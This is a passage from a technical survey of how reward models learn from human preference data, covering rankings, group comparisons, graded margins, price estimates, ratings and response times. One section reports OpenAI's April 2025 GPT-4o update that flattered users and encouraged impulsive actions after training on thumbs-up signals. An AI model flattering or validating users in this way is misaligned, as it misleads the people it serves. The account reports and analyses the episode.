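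One mistake can also affect several pairs. If the annotator overlooks a false statement in D and ranks D first, all three pairs that include D are wrong. Three annotators who each judged one of those pairs would be unlikely to all make the same mistake. Treating the six pairs as independent therefore makes the estimates look more certain than they are.

When the rankings are complete and follow the Plackett–Luce model, the estimated scores still approach the right values as data accumulate, because each pair taken alone follows the Bradley–Terry formula. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016) explains that splitting partial answers into pairs can produce an error that no amount of data removes. In best-worst choices, for example, the order of A and D goes unrecorded whenever both land in the middle, which happens more often when the annotator finds them similar.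 With the strengths above, A should beat D in 66.7% of comparisons, but it wins 67.8% of the recorded ones, so the bias here is tiny.

One alternative to fitting the Plackett–Luce formula directly is to use only pairs with no candidate in common, such as B with C and A with D. In the model, such pairs are independent if the developer chooses them without looking at the order, and *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) splits its rankings this way for that reason. But a ranking of four then gives only two comparisons instead of six. Another option, which *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings* (2014) considers, is to keep all the pairs and give each a weight of 1/(*k* − 1), where *k* is the number of candidates. With four candidates, each of the six pairs has a weight of one third, so their total weight is two, the same as for the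 two separate pairs.

### How InstructGPT used rankings

Ouyang and colleagues encountered the problem of dependent pairs in 2022. To collect comparisons faster, they had annotators rank between four and nine replies to each prompt, which gave between 6 and 36 pairs per ranking. Their data for the reward model covered about 33,000 prompts. At first they shuffled the pairs from all the rankings together and trained on them as if they were independent. The reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, meaning that it learned the particular examples instead of patterns that apply to new ones.

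The reason is that each reply in a ranking of nine belongs to eight pairs, so the network could adjust to the same text eight times in one pass. Reward models are sensitive to such repetition, and Lambert notes that developers still usually train them for only one pass to avoid overfitting.

Ouyang and colleagues eliminated the overfitting by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together and adjusting the model once for the whole set. For a ranking of *K* replies, they averaged the usual Bradley–Terry loss over its $K(K-1)/2$ pairs. The model then predicted new comparisons much better. Training also took less computation, because the network processed each reply once per ranking instead of once for every pair that included it.

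Averaging also has a drawback, because it gives a ranking of nine items the same weight as a ranking of four, although the longer ranking can carry four times as much information. With weights of 1/(*K* − 1), the longer ranking would count a little more than twice as much.

### Does the whole ranking teach more than its pairs?

In theory, fitting the whole ranking makes better use of large amounts of data. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, compared the two approaches in simulations of a robot arm that had to open a drawer, close a door or press a button. The labels came from a vision-language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which ranked three, four or five images by how far the task had progressed. The experiment therefore tests only the learning method, not how well people rank.

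The researchers trained one set of reward models with the Plackett–Luce formula and another on pairs split from rankings collected in the same way. Three tasks and three ranking sizes gave nine comparisons, with five training runs per method in each. The largest difference was on the button task with five images, where the robot succeeded 26% of the time with Plackett–Luce and 7% with split pairs. None of the nine differences was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Success rates varied so much between runs that the experiment could have detected only a very large advantage.

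The experiment also included a system that asked for one pairwise comparison wherever the others asked for a ranking. Its robots succeeded on 89% of drawer trials, 39% of door trials and 38% of button trials. Plackett–Luce reached 86%, 54% and 41% with the ranking size that worked best on each task, and choosing the size this way biases the results in its favor. Each ranking contained three to ten pairs instead of one, but the robots did not perform clearly better.

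*LiPO* gives more encouraging results for lists, though again people didn't rank the replies in its main experiments. Liu, Qin and colleagues had a language model write eight replies to each prompt, then scored them with a model trained on human preferences. Training on all the pairs in a list worked better than sampling one pair at a time. Their best method also used pairs, but gave more weight to those whose order mattered most, based on their positions in the list and the gap between their labels. It outperformed the Plackett–Luce loss. So longer lists can help, and how a developer weights the pairs may matter more than whether the formula covers the whole ranking.

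### Comparing whole groups

Rankings require a separate place for every candidate. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface that lets people judge many robot movements with one decision. Its exploration view is a circular chart of all the movements from the current round, in which a clustering program places similar ones together. Each inner segment is one movement, and the outer segments are progressively larger groups. The user clicks on two groups, and their videos appear side by side in the comparison view, where the user can remove a video or move it to the other group before choosing the better group.

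Grey lines in the chart suggest comparisons on which three copies of the reward model disagree, and coloured lines show the user's earlier choices. The chart does not show the reward model's predicted scores because they might influence the user.

If one group has five movements and the other has three, the choice implies 15 pairs. The program samples only five pairs, the size of the larger group, and includes every movement at least once. The researchers first used every possible pair, but the robots often got stuck in mediocre behaviour. They say that sampling fewer pairs keeps the system from overfitting to a poor reward.

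They first tested the method with simulated users on six tasks, with five training runs for each task and method. Interactive groupwise comparison produced final returns 69% higher than pairwise comparison, a statistically significant difference. The researchers calculated this figure from normalised results across very different tasks, so it does not mean that a typical robot scored 69% more. On the original scales, the average return rose from 1,221 to 2,053 for the one-legged Hopper, but only from 762 to 770 for the simple task GridWorld.

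The interactive method gained partly because it recorded more preferences, an average of 690 against 400 for pairwise comparison. With the same number of preferences, it still had the higher average, but the difference was no longer significant. Under this limit, a version in which the program chose all the groups did significantly worse than pairwise comparison. Judging groups therefore helped only by producing more preferences, while the interactive version also chose more useful comparisons. The simulated user had an unrealistic advantage in choosing them because it could see the groups' true scores, whereas a real person has to estimate quality from the videos.

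Ten people with at least a year's experience in reinforcement learning then used both interfaces to train the Hopper, following instructions very similar to those Christiano and colleagues had used for it. Each person gave feedback for 21 minutes with each interface, and the researchers varied which came first.

| | Pairwise | Interactive groupwise |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences recorded | Baseline | 87% more |
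| Preferences that contradicted the true score | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average return of the trained robot | 648 | 1,043 |

Nine of the ten participants recorded more preferences with groups, and seven trained a better robot. The researchers did not claim statistical significance for the difference in returns, because the sample was small. The 87% increase is in the pairs that the program extracted, not in the decisions that participants made, since one decision about two groups of five adds five preferences.

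Participants rated the groupwise interface as more efficient and useful but harder to use. The participant who trained the best robot called pairwise comparison "less cognitively demanding". Kompatscher and colleagues recommend their method for trained, attentive users and for fewer than 200 movements per round. A careless choice does more damage when it covers ten videos than when it covers two. The method also relies on people taking in several short clips quickly, which they cannot do with ten long essays.

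Larger queries also suit images, for the same reason. *K-Sort Arena* (2024) describes a public platform where people compare the outputs of more than two image or video generators at once. The evidence that this is more efficient than comparing two at a time comes from simulated experiments, although the platform has also collected many real votes.

### Long lists and uncertain middles

Sceptics object that people tire of long lists and order the middle almost at random, and experiments partly support them. Liang, Glover and Hawkins (2026), in *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking*, compared full ranking with best-worst choice in three experiments. The two methods led to similar preferences overall. But when people repeated the task, even minutes later, their rankings were less consistent than their best-worst choices. Best-worst choices also distinguished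 more finely among options that people neither loved nor hated.

This result comes from using many overlapping sets. Each best-worst choice leaves the order of the middle items open, but a middling reply may be the best of one set and the worst of another, and these choices together give it a position in the overall ranking. A person who ranks a long list once has to place that reply among its close neighbours in a single attempt.

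*Rating versus ranking in a Delphi survey*, a randomised trial in which panels prioritised a list of items, shows a similar pattern. The rating and ranking panels broadly agreed on the top items but differed significantly from the seventh item on, and differences were more common among items of moderate importance. This is weaker evidence against ranking, because the trial compared ranking with rating and some of the differences may come from the rules for choosing which items to keep. The researchers considered having people rank longer lists, but warned that the extra mental effort could have made the answers worse.

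Some uncertainty about the order of middling candidates is harmless. Their scores are often similar, so even careful annotators will sometimes swap them, and both the Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce models allow for this. It is harmful to make annotators rank candidates when they see no difference, just as it is to make them choose between two equal replies. Developers can allow ties instead, and the tie model of Firth and colleagues covers choices among several candidates as well as pairs.

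The order in which people work through a list may matter too. *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years*, a review of health surveys, cites arguments for limiting the number of alternatives and for paying attention to how respondents produce their rankings. The Plackett–Luce model assumes that annotators build a ranking by repeatedly picking the best remaining candidate. If they start by eliminating the worst instead, the same opinions may produce rankings with different probabilities.

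Best-worst choice avoids the longest lists but still takes effort. *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017) leaves open which format is mentally harder. A best-worst question makes people consider four items at once, while a rating question shows only one, which they still have to place sensibly in relation to the others.

Interface design also affects the quality of the answers. Han, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Baby Bear*, had workers judge how positive product reviews were. One interface had two columns of buttons, one for choosing the best review and one for the worst. In the other, workers dragged the reviews along a vertical bar, using the spacing to show how far apart they thought the reviews were. The buttons gave more consistent results, and fewer reviews ended up far from where they belonged.

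Han and colleagues then used best-worst choices to sort a large collection of reviews. Workers first picked the best and worst of four reviews. Each later question showed those two with two new reviews, so workers could place each new one above, between or below them. One round sorted the reviews into three groups, and repeating this within each group gave 27 groups after three rounds. The order was good, but workers had to judge the reviews again in every round, so three rounds cost about three times as much as one. The researchers also cite an earlier finding that best-worst questions take about 4.5 times as long as assigning items to categories. For large collections, they recommend asking people to rate each review once with a slider, which gave a similar order for much less work.

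## The case for asking how good, or how much better

Rankings and best-worst choices yield more information about order from each reading, but they still don't record the size of any difference. Critics of ordinal data say a learning system needs those sizes whenever it must weigh a loss in one place against a gain in another. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, give the example of choosing between a safe action with mediocre results and a risky one that usually goes well but occasionally ends in catastrophe. Suppose a good result is worth 1, a mediocre one 0, and the risk of catastrophe is 10%. If a catastrophe is worth −2, the risky action is worth 0.7 on average and beats the safe one. If a catastrophe is worth −100, the three results are still in the same order, but the risky action is worth −9.1 on average and the safe one is better.

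### Two models and two prompts

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) formalised this complaint in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. They prove that if a developer has only comparisons between replies to the same prompt, no training method can always find the available language model the developer would like best, however many comparisons it receives.

The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Suppose model 1 gives the better answer to a question about a medicine dose, model 2 writes the better thank-you letter, and the two models are otherwise identical. One developer runs a health service and another runs a letter-writing app. They agree on which reply to each prompt is better, so they supply the same comparisons. But the first developer wants model 1 and the second wants model 2. A training method given the same data will choose the same model for both, so one developer gets the wrong model. Full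 rankings of the replies to each prompt wouldn't help, because the developers would agree on those too.

Counting wins can favour the wrong model. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, one model fixes a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, and the other improves two replies by 0.2 each. The second model wins on two of the three prompts, although its improvements total only 0.4.

The theorem shows that ordinal data are sometimes insufficient, not that they usually are. If one model is better almost everywhere, order is enough. To see whether trade-offs occur in practice, Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out comparisons while they trained a model with direct preference optimisation. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the prompts ended higher than it had started. Training did improve results on some prompts while worsening them on others, although in some of these cases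 the annotator may have made an odd choice.

The theorem also covers only comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Asking the developers which of two whole models they prefer would settle which is better, and that question is also ordinal, but a person might need weeks to decide between two chatbots.

### Do choice frequencies reveal the distances?

Defenders of pairwise comparison can reply that the theorem treats every answer as certain, while real annotators waver. The Bradley–Terry model uses this variation to estimate how much better one option is than another. If 99% of annotators prefer the correct dose and 55% prefer the tidier letter, the estimated gaps are 4.6 and 0.2, so the system can learn that the correct dose is the larger improvement.

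This works only if the noise in people's judgements is the same for every pair. Let $u_i$ and $u_j$ be the true values of two replies and *n* the amount of noise in judging this particular pair. The chance that reply *i* wins is then

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{u_i - u_j}{n}\right)$$

The Bradley–Terry model sets *n* to 1 everywhere. Suppose instead that everybody notices a spelling mistake, while few annotators can tell a safe dose from a dangerous one:

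| Improvement | True gap | Noise | Share who prefer the better reply | Gap the model estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected spelling | 0.2 | 0.05 | 98% | 4 |
| Correct dose | 5 | 5 | 73% | 1 |

The model now rates the spelling correction four times as important as the dose, although its true value is only 1/25 as large. Whitfill and Slocum describe a milder version, in which nearly everybody picks the better reply in both cases and the model rates the two improvements as equal.

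Comparisons also leave a separate constant undetermined for each question, but this is harmless here because every model answers every question, so the constants add the same amount to each model's total. Unequal noise is a problem because it gives each question its own unit of measurement.

Two further objections from Whitfill and Slocum are less convincing. They point out that real datasets usually contain one answer per pair, but reward models pool the answers on similar pairs, as described earlier. They also collected direct estimates of the gaps, which did not follow the logistic curve. But the curve in the Bradley–Terry model describes the error in judging one pair and does not restrict how the gaps are spread across pairs.

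### Putting a price on an improvement

Whitfill and Slocum obtained those direct estimates by asking five annotators how much they would pay to replace one reply with another. The annotators judged over 25,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena. Unlike dollar amounts, ratings are not necessarily proportional to value, so a reply rated 5 may not be five times as good as one rated 1. The researchers propose dividing each annotator's prices by the standard deviation of those prices, so that people who named large sums don't dominate. The annotators said that naming a price made each judgement take about 6–10% longer.

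The prices look sensible in the two examples in the paper. In one, a reply about common data structures consisted only of the spreadsheet error "#NAME?", and the price of a full answer was 6.34 on the adjusted scale. In the other, both replies explained the term "nuclear family" correctly, and the price of the more formal one was 0.13. But nobody paid these prices, and survey respondents often name sums they would not pay. Dividing by the standard deviation removes exaggeration that applies equally to everything, but not exaggeration limited to certain topics.

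The training rule asks the gap between two scores to match the stated price *w*:

$$L = \big(r(x, y') - r(x, y) - w\big)^2$$

If the price is 3 and the current gap is 1, the loss is 4. Whitfill and Slocum prove that this rule finds the best model when the data cover every pair and the prices are accurate. They applied the same idea to direct preference optimisation and compared the result with the ordinary version, which learns only from the order.

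In the first test, the two models differed on only three prompts, so annotators could also say which model they preferred overall. Across 401 cases, training on prices selected the preferred model 90% of the time and training on order 83%. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, prices led to the right choice 92% of the time and order 33% (if the annotator liked both models equally, either choice counted as right). So the problem in the theorem does occur with real judgements, but in this test order alone usually selected the same model as prices.

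They then trained a seven-billion-parameter language model on the full set of human judgements:

| Measure | Trained on order | Trained on prices |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred reply | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance (judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, differences of substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
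| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard test | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Prices barely changed how often the model was right overall, but it did better on expensive improvements and 11 points worse on style. The method should produce this shift if style matters less. The researchers give no margins of error for these figures, so the differences of two or three points may be chance.

The effect was larger in a simulation that used a reward model in place of the annotators, where training on exact gaps gave a 50% higher average reward than training on order alone. In the robot experiments of Christiano and colleagues, however, exact scores worked worse than comparisons, so the benefit of cardinal data also depends on the learning method.

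### Grading a comparison

Annotators have less to do when they give a graded comparison than when they name a price, since they only add a word such as "slightly" or "much". That word can also suggest which item is better in a pair that nobody compared. As Kaufmann and colleagues point out, if A is much better than C but only slightly better than B, then B is probably better than C.

Meta used four grades for its Llama 2 chatbot: significantly better, better, slightly better, and negligibly better or unsure. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how its developers put the grades into the reward model's loss as a margin *m*, with larger margins for stronger preferences:

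$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l) - m\big)$$

Suppose the winning reply's score is 1 higher than the losing reply's. Without a margin, the loss is 0.31 and training pushes the scores apart with a strength of 0.27. With a margin of 2, the loss is 1.31 and the strength is 0.73. The network therefore has to separate the scores further when the annotator reported a strong preference. According to *Llama 2*, the margin made the helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on pairs that were easy to tell apart.

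The grades carried information. On new comparisons, the helpfulness model picked the annotator's choice 81% of the time when the grade was "significantly better", but only 55% when it was "negligibly better or unsure". For the safety model, the figures were 94% and 55%. Annotators also agreed with one another more often when the replies were clearly different, so a strong grade may mean that the difference is important or only that it is obvious.

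The next version made less use of the grades. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports four similar levels, with "marginally better" as the weakest. The developers used the grades only as a filter. They trained on pairs graded "significantly better" or "better", treated the two grades alike, and discarded the rest. They also dropped the margin because it helped less as the data grew. Annotators could also improve the winning reply by editing it themselves or prompting the model to revise it. Some prompts therefore had three ranked replies, with the edited one first, then the chosen one, then the rejected one.

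Margins also require somebody to decide how many points "slightly" is worth. The default in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) numbers the grades at equal intervals, so the step from grade 1 to grade 2 counts as much as the step from 3 to 4. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) avoids the numbers by asking which of two preferences is stronger. A preference is strong, for example, when the prompt asks for a poem about dogs and the rejected poem describes a cat. The answers are ordinal, but they compare improvements on different prompts, which is the information missing in the two-prompt case. However, the judge has to consider four replies instead of two. The judge in this work was GPT-4.1, so the results don't show how well people would answer.

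**Soft labels** are an alternative to margins. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, give each comparison a number *Z* between 0 and 1 instead of naming a winner. With *d* as the score of the first reply minus that of the second, the loss is

$$L = -Z \log \sigma(d) - (1 - Z)\log \sigma(-d)$$

A *Z* of 1 gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, and a *Z* of 0.5 treats a tie as half a win for each side. If "slightly better" is given a *Z* of 0.75, the loss is smallest when the gap between the scores is 1.1, because σ(1.1) is 0.75. Training reduces any larger gap. With a margin, by contrast, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

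Liu and colleagues assume that the average label equals the share of the population that prefers the first reply. They suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer it. Under this assumption, they prove that finer labels lower the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a model can fit random noise, because finer labels can vary less around the same average. For example, if 80% of people prefer the first reply, yes-or-no labels have a variance of 0.16. With "same" as a third option, labels can still average 0.8 by being "better" 60% of the time and "same" 40% of the time, which reduces the variance to 0.06. With unlimited data the advantage disappears, because both kinds of label lead to the same average loss.

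They tested this by training two small reward models on labels of different fineness. The table shows accuracy on a separate benchmark, averaged over five runs:

| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding the middle option. But a larger reward model generated all the labels, using a method that ensured they were right on average. The study did not test whether people's use of "slightly" is also right on average.

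This definition of the grades also doesn't solve the two-prompt problem. Almost everybody prefers a reply without an obvious spelling mistake, so the correct label is close to 1, just as it is when the mistake is an obvious medical error. Developers who want grades to reflect importance have to ask annotators about it.

Graded human judgements are now openly available. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes one such dataset and uses reward models built from it to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Llama's Arena-Hard score rose from 62.4 to 87.0 with the English reward model, compared with 80.7 for the best earlier reward model tested. The data are clearly useful, but this result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the grades rather than the prompts, the replies or the annotators' care.

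### Learning from ratings and thumbs

Because annotators rate each reply against a standard, ratings can show that two replies are both bad, which even a perfect graded comparison cannot. A seven-point scale also carries up to 2.8 bits per answer, compared with one bit for a choice between two replies. Some experiments suggest that people find rating less tiring than comparing, but other experiments have found that ratings are less consistent.

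The simplest way to learn from ratings is to train a network to predict the number itself, with a loss such as $(r(x,y) - 6)^2$ for a reply rated 6. This assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 6 to 7. For thumbs up and down, a developer can use the logistic function again:

$$P(\text{thumbs up}) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - b\big)$$

Here *b* is the score at which half of users approve of a reply. The formula uses one reply's score instead of the difference between two, so fixing *b* gives the scale the zero point that comparisons lack. But strict and generous users need different values of *b*. KTO, a 2024 method, trains language models on such approve-or-disapprove ratings, without any pairs of replies.

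Researchers in robotics have tried to use ratings without assuming that the steps between them are equal. An earlier method, rating-based reinforcement learning, divides the range of predicted scores into bands, one for each rating. Its loss pulls each movement's predicted score towards the middle of the band for its rating. With three equal bands between 0 and 1, it pulls the scores of all movements rated "bad" towards about 0.17, even if some are much worse than others.

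Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, replace the bands with ranks. At each step, their method R4 takes one movement from each rating class, predicts a total score for each, and ranks these predictions from 0 upwards. The loss is the average squared difference between the predicted rank and the person's rating:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\hat R_i - c_i\big)^2$$

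Suppose a person rated three movements 1 (neutral), 2 (good) and 0 (bad), and the network ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The good movement is ranked correctly and the other two are each off by one, so the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67. Ordinary ranks change in jumps, which gives the training algorithm no gradient to follow, so the method uses "soft" ranks that change gradually as the scores change. For scores of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5, the soft ranks are 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5 instead of 1, 0 and 2.

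Kharyal and colleagues prove that the best solutions to this problem are exactly the reward functions that put the classes in the person's order. The earlier method can exclude the person's true reward function because it forces the movements in a class together. The proof assumes that people never put a movement in the wrong class.

In tests with simulated ratings on six robot tasks, R4 learned significantly faster on three tasks and reached significantly higher final scores on four, compared with the earlier method and three comparison-based methods. Eight people then gave 100 ratings each on one or both of two tasks. They chose their own scales, which ranged from 4 to 12 classes, and some used certain classes only once. From the same ratings, robots trained with R4 still learned faster and performed better than those trained with the earlier method. Participants rated their overall workload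 at about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7.

R4 succeeds partly by ignoring what advocates of ratings value most. Its loss depends only on ranks, so it isn't affected by adding a constant to all predicted scores or by the size of the gaps between classes. Ratings still have a practical benefit, because one rating places a movement relative to every movement in the other classes, without a separate comparison for each pair.

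### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Companies like thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings because millions of users give them for free, but a ChatGPT update showed the risk of relying on them. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it three days later.

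OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. The company considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable replies, and the update also contained other changes, including ones to memory and the use of fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company published no experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs, so they probably contributed to the problem but have not been shown to be its only cause.

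OpenAI tested the update before release but had no specific test for sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users' feedback was positive. That feedback included thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, so the decision relied partly on the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded.

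A different format might not have prevented this. Someone who gives a flattering reply a thumbs up may also prefer it to a more honest one in a comparison. OpenAI said in its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That concerns when people judge, which matters whatever form their answers take.

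### Response time as an unasked measure

Systems can also estimate how strong a preference is without asking about it. People tend to choose quickly when one option is much better and slowly when the two are close, and a program can record the time they take without extra work for the annotator.

Psychologists explain this pattern with the drift-diffusion model. While a person considers two options, evidence builds up in favour of one or the other. It moves on average at a speed equal to the true gap *u* between the options, with random fluctuations on top. The person chooses when the evidence reaches a barrier at +*a* for the first option or −*a* for the second. In the simple version that these methods use, the chance of choosing the first option and the average decision time are

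$$P = \sigma(2au) \qquad \mathbb{E}[t] = \frac{a}{u}\tanh(au)$$

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a different unit. With the barrier at 1, the two formulas give:

| True gap | Share who choose the better option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
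| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

Decision times add the most information when the gap between two options is large. Nearly everyone then chooses the same option, but the decision time still halves when the gap grows from 2 to 4. For small gaps, the times hardly change, while the choices change a lot.

The barrier also helps explain why equal gaps can produce different choice frequencies. A cautious person with a barrier of 2 and a gap of 0.5 picks the better option 88% of the time, as does a person with a barrier of 1 and a gap of 1. The two can't be told apart by their choices alone, but the cautious person takes four times as long to decide.

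*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) derives a simple estimate from the model. If choosing the first option counts as +1 and the second as −1, the average choice divided by the average decision time equals *u*/*a*. In this model, a person's barrier is the same for every choice, so the ratio puts that person's options in the right order. The researchers fitted the model to each participant in three existing datasets of choices and response times, then simulated further answers. With a fixed amount of time for questions, a search that used response times found the best option more reliably than one that used only choices. But the method needs attentive people, because a crowd worker who looks away for ten seconds seems to have a weak preference.

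This estimate relies on averages over repeated answers to the same query, which reward-model data rarely contain. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, developed a loss that works when each pair appears only once. With the barrier at 1, it is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Y - (T - t(X))\,\tilde r(X) - r(X)\,t(X)\big)^2\Big]$$

*X* is the pair, *Y* is the choice (+1 or −1), *T* is the recorded decision time, and *r* is the gap the network should learn. The loss also requires a prediction *t* of the average time and a rough estimate $\tilde r$ of the gap, which can come from ordinary Bradley–Terry training. Without the middle term, any error in the predicted time would directly distort the result. The middle term cancels this effect to a first approximation, so small errors in *t* and $\tilde r$ have little effect on the result.

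Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for simple linear reward functions, the error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards when learning from choices alone, but only polynomially when response times are included. When two options' rewards differ by 4, people choose the worse one about three times in 10,000, so it takes thousands of answers to tell this gap from a larger one. The new loss also did better in tests with linear functions, neural networks and a collection of generated images. But they simulated every response time with the diffusion model, even for the images, so the tests show how the loss performs if that model is right.

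The assumption that faster choices reflect stronger preferences is less likely to be right for long texts, because the recorded time includes reading, which depends on the text's length and difficulty and can take far longer than the decision. Annotators also differ in speed. *ResponseRank* handles these differences by comparing times only within similar groups, such as the answers of one annotator, and by using only their order. Suppose an annotator prefers B to A after 1.2 seconds and D to C after 2.3 seconds. The method ranks the gap between B and A first, the gap between D and C second, and a fixed gap of zero last, then fits the Plackett–Luce model to this ranking. If a group has only one comparison, the loss is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. In simulations, the method matched Bradley–Terry training with 61–83% of the data.

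The same method can use other signs of how strong a preference is. In tests with language models, Kaufmann and colleagues ranked comparisons by how much annotators agreed, and they report that the method again made better use of the data. Even noise-free response times would not measure importance, because people can spot a misspelled word in a second but may need several minutes to notice a dangerous dose.

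## The case for mixing ratings and comparisons

Developers can use both ratings and comparisons. Advocates of mixing argue that a rating shows roughly how good a candidate is, while a comparison separates candidates of similar quality. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues give the example of texts about climate change in *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026). An annotator can quickly rate a denialist's text as harmful and an expert's account as reliable. It takes more thought to decide which of two good explanations a website should recommend more often, and ratings may not help, because both could get top marks.

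Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, tested whether comparisons pick up differences that ratings miss. Their annotators rated two replies on a five-point scale and then chose the better one. When both replies had the same helpfulness rating, the annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. But some of that consistency may be chance, because the annotators could not declare a tie and the researchers kept only the three most similar answers for each pair. If annotators who saw no difference had picked a slight winner at random, three annotators would all have agreed a quarter of the time, and at least three out of five would always have agreed.

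*Towards Standardized Light Field Quality Assessment* (Mahmoudpour, Farias and colleagues, 2026) uses this division of labour in a test of light-field images, which record a scene from many viewpoints. Fifty observers rated degraded versions against the original as the same, slightly worse, worse or much worse. A program then chose up to 200 comparisons for each observer, pairing only versions that the observer had rated both "slightly worse" or both "worse".

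The researchers combined ratings and comparisons into one set of scores and used them to predict 3,545 comparisons made at one laboratory. Combined scores from a second laboratory predicted these choices better than the first laboratory's own ratings did. The combined scores gave the observers' actual choices an average probability (geometric mean) of 35%, against 33% for the ratings. Assigning 50% to each option would have scored higher than either, so both sets of scores led to far too confident predictions about close pairs.

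### One score behind both answers

To combine the answers, a statistical model has to explain ratings and comparisons with the same latent score. The Bradley–Terry model can handle the comparisons. For ratings, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, use a standard statistical model called the ordered logit. A candidate makes an impression equal to its score *s* plus random noise. Cutpoints ψ divide the possible impressions into intervals, one for each rating:

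$$P(\text{rating } k) = \sigma(\psi_k - s) - \sigma(\psi_{k-1} - s)$$

The outermost cutpoints are minus and plus infinity. The others don't have to be evenly spaced, so the step from 1 to 2 can be larger than the step from 6 to 7. Suppose a scale has three levels, with cutpoints at −0.5 and 1.5, and the two replies about South Africa have their usual scores:

| Reply | Score | Bad | Fair | Good |
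|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuma | 0 | 38% | 44% | 18% |
| Ramaphosa | 1 | 18% | 44% | 38% |

If annotators rate the replies independently, both replies get the same rating a third of the time. The Ramaphosa reply gets the higher rating in 48% of cases and the lower one in 19%. With the same scores, it has a 73% chance of winning a direct comparison.

A program can fit one set of scores to both ratings and comparisons by finding the scores that make the product of all the answers' probabilities largest. Ratings can then fill gaps in the comparisons. If annotators compare A with B and C with D, but never compare across the two pairs, the program can use a few ratings to place A relative to C, which it cannot do from the comparisons alone.

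*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) scores language models in this way and uses a hand-set weight to control how much each form counts. Baur and colleagues use no such weight; their approach automatically counts a noisier form for less, provided the model's noise level is accurate.

### A rating as a comparison with a threshold

Fageot and colleagues bring the two forms closer together in a model called SCoRa (Scoring from Comparisons and Ratings). It treats every rating as a comparison between the candidate and an imaginary candidate with score $\theta_0$. A thumbs up means that the real candidate won. The program learns this threshold from the data, along with the scores. On a scale with more levels, the probability of a rating *t* is

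$$P(t) \propto g(t)\, e^{\,t\,(s_i - \theta_0)}$$

where *g* describes the ratings of a candidate exactly at the threshold. Suppose the scale runs −1, 0, 1 and all three are equally likely at the threshold. A candidate one point above it then gets a 1 in 67% of ratings, a 0 in 24% and a −1 in 9%. For comparisons, the model uses the same formula with another candidate's score in place of $\theta_0$, so it can take graded comparisons as well as simple choices.

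SCoRa also assumes that very large scores are unlikely. With this assumption, Fageot and colleagues prove that exactly one set of scores fits the data best. They also prove a limit on how far any single answer can move the scores, as long as the answers have a maximum. This limit protects the results against a few careless or hostile annotators.

Another guarantee is monotonicity. If an annotator raises an existing rating of a candidate, the candidate's lead over the threshold cannot shrink, and if an existing comparison changes in its favour, its lead over the opponent cannot shrink. Adding a new answer increases a lead only if the answer is more favourable than the model's prediction. The candidate in the example has an expected rating of about 0.58, so one more rating of 0, the neutral level, would lower its lead.

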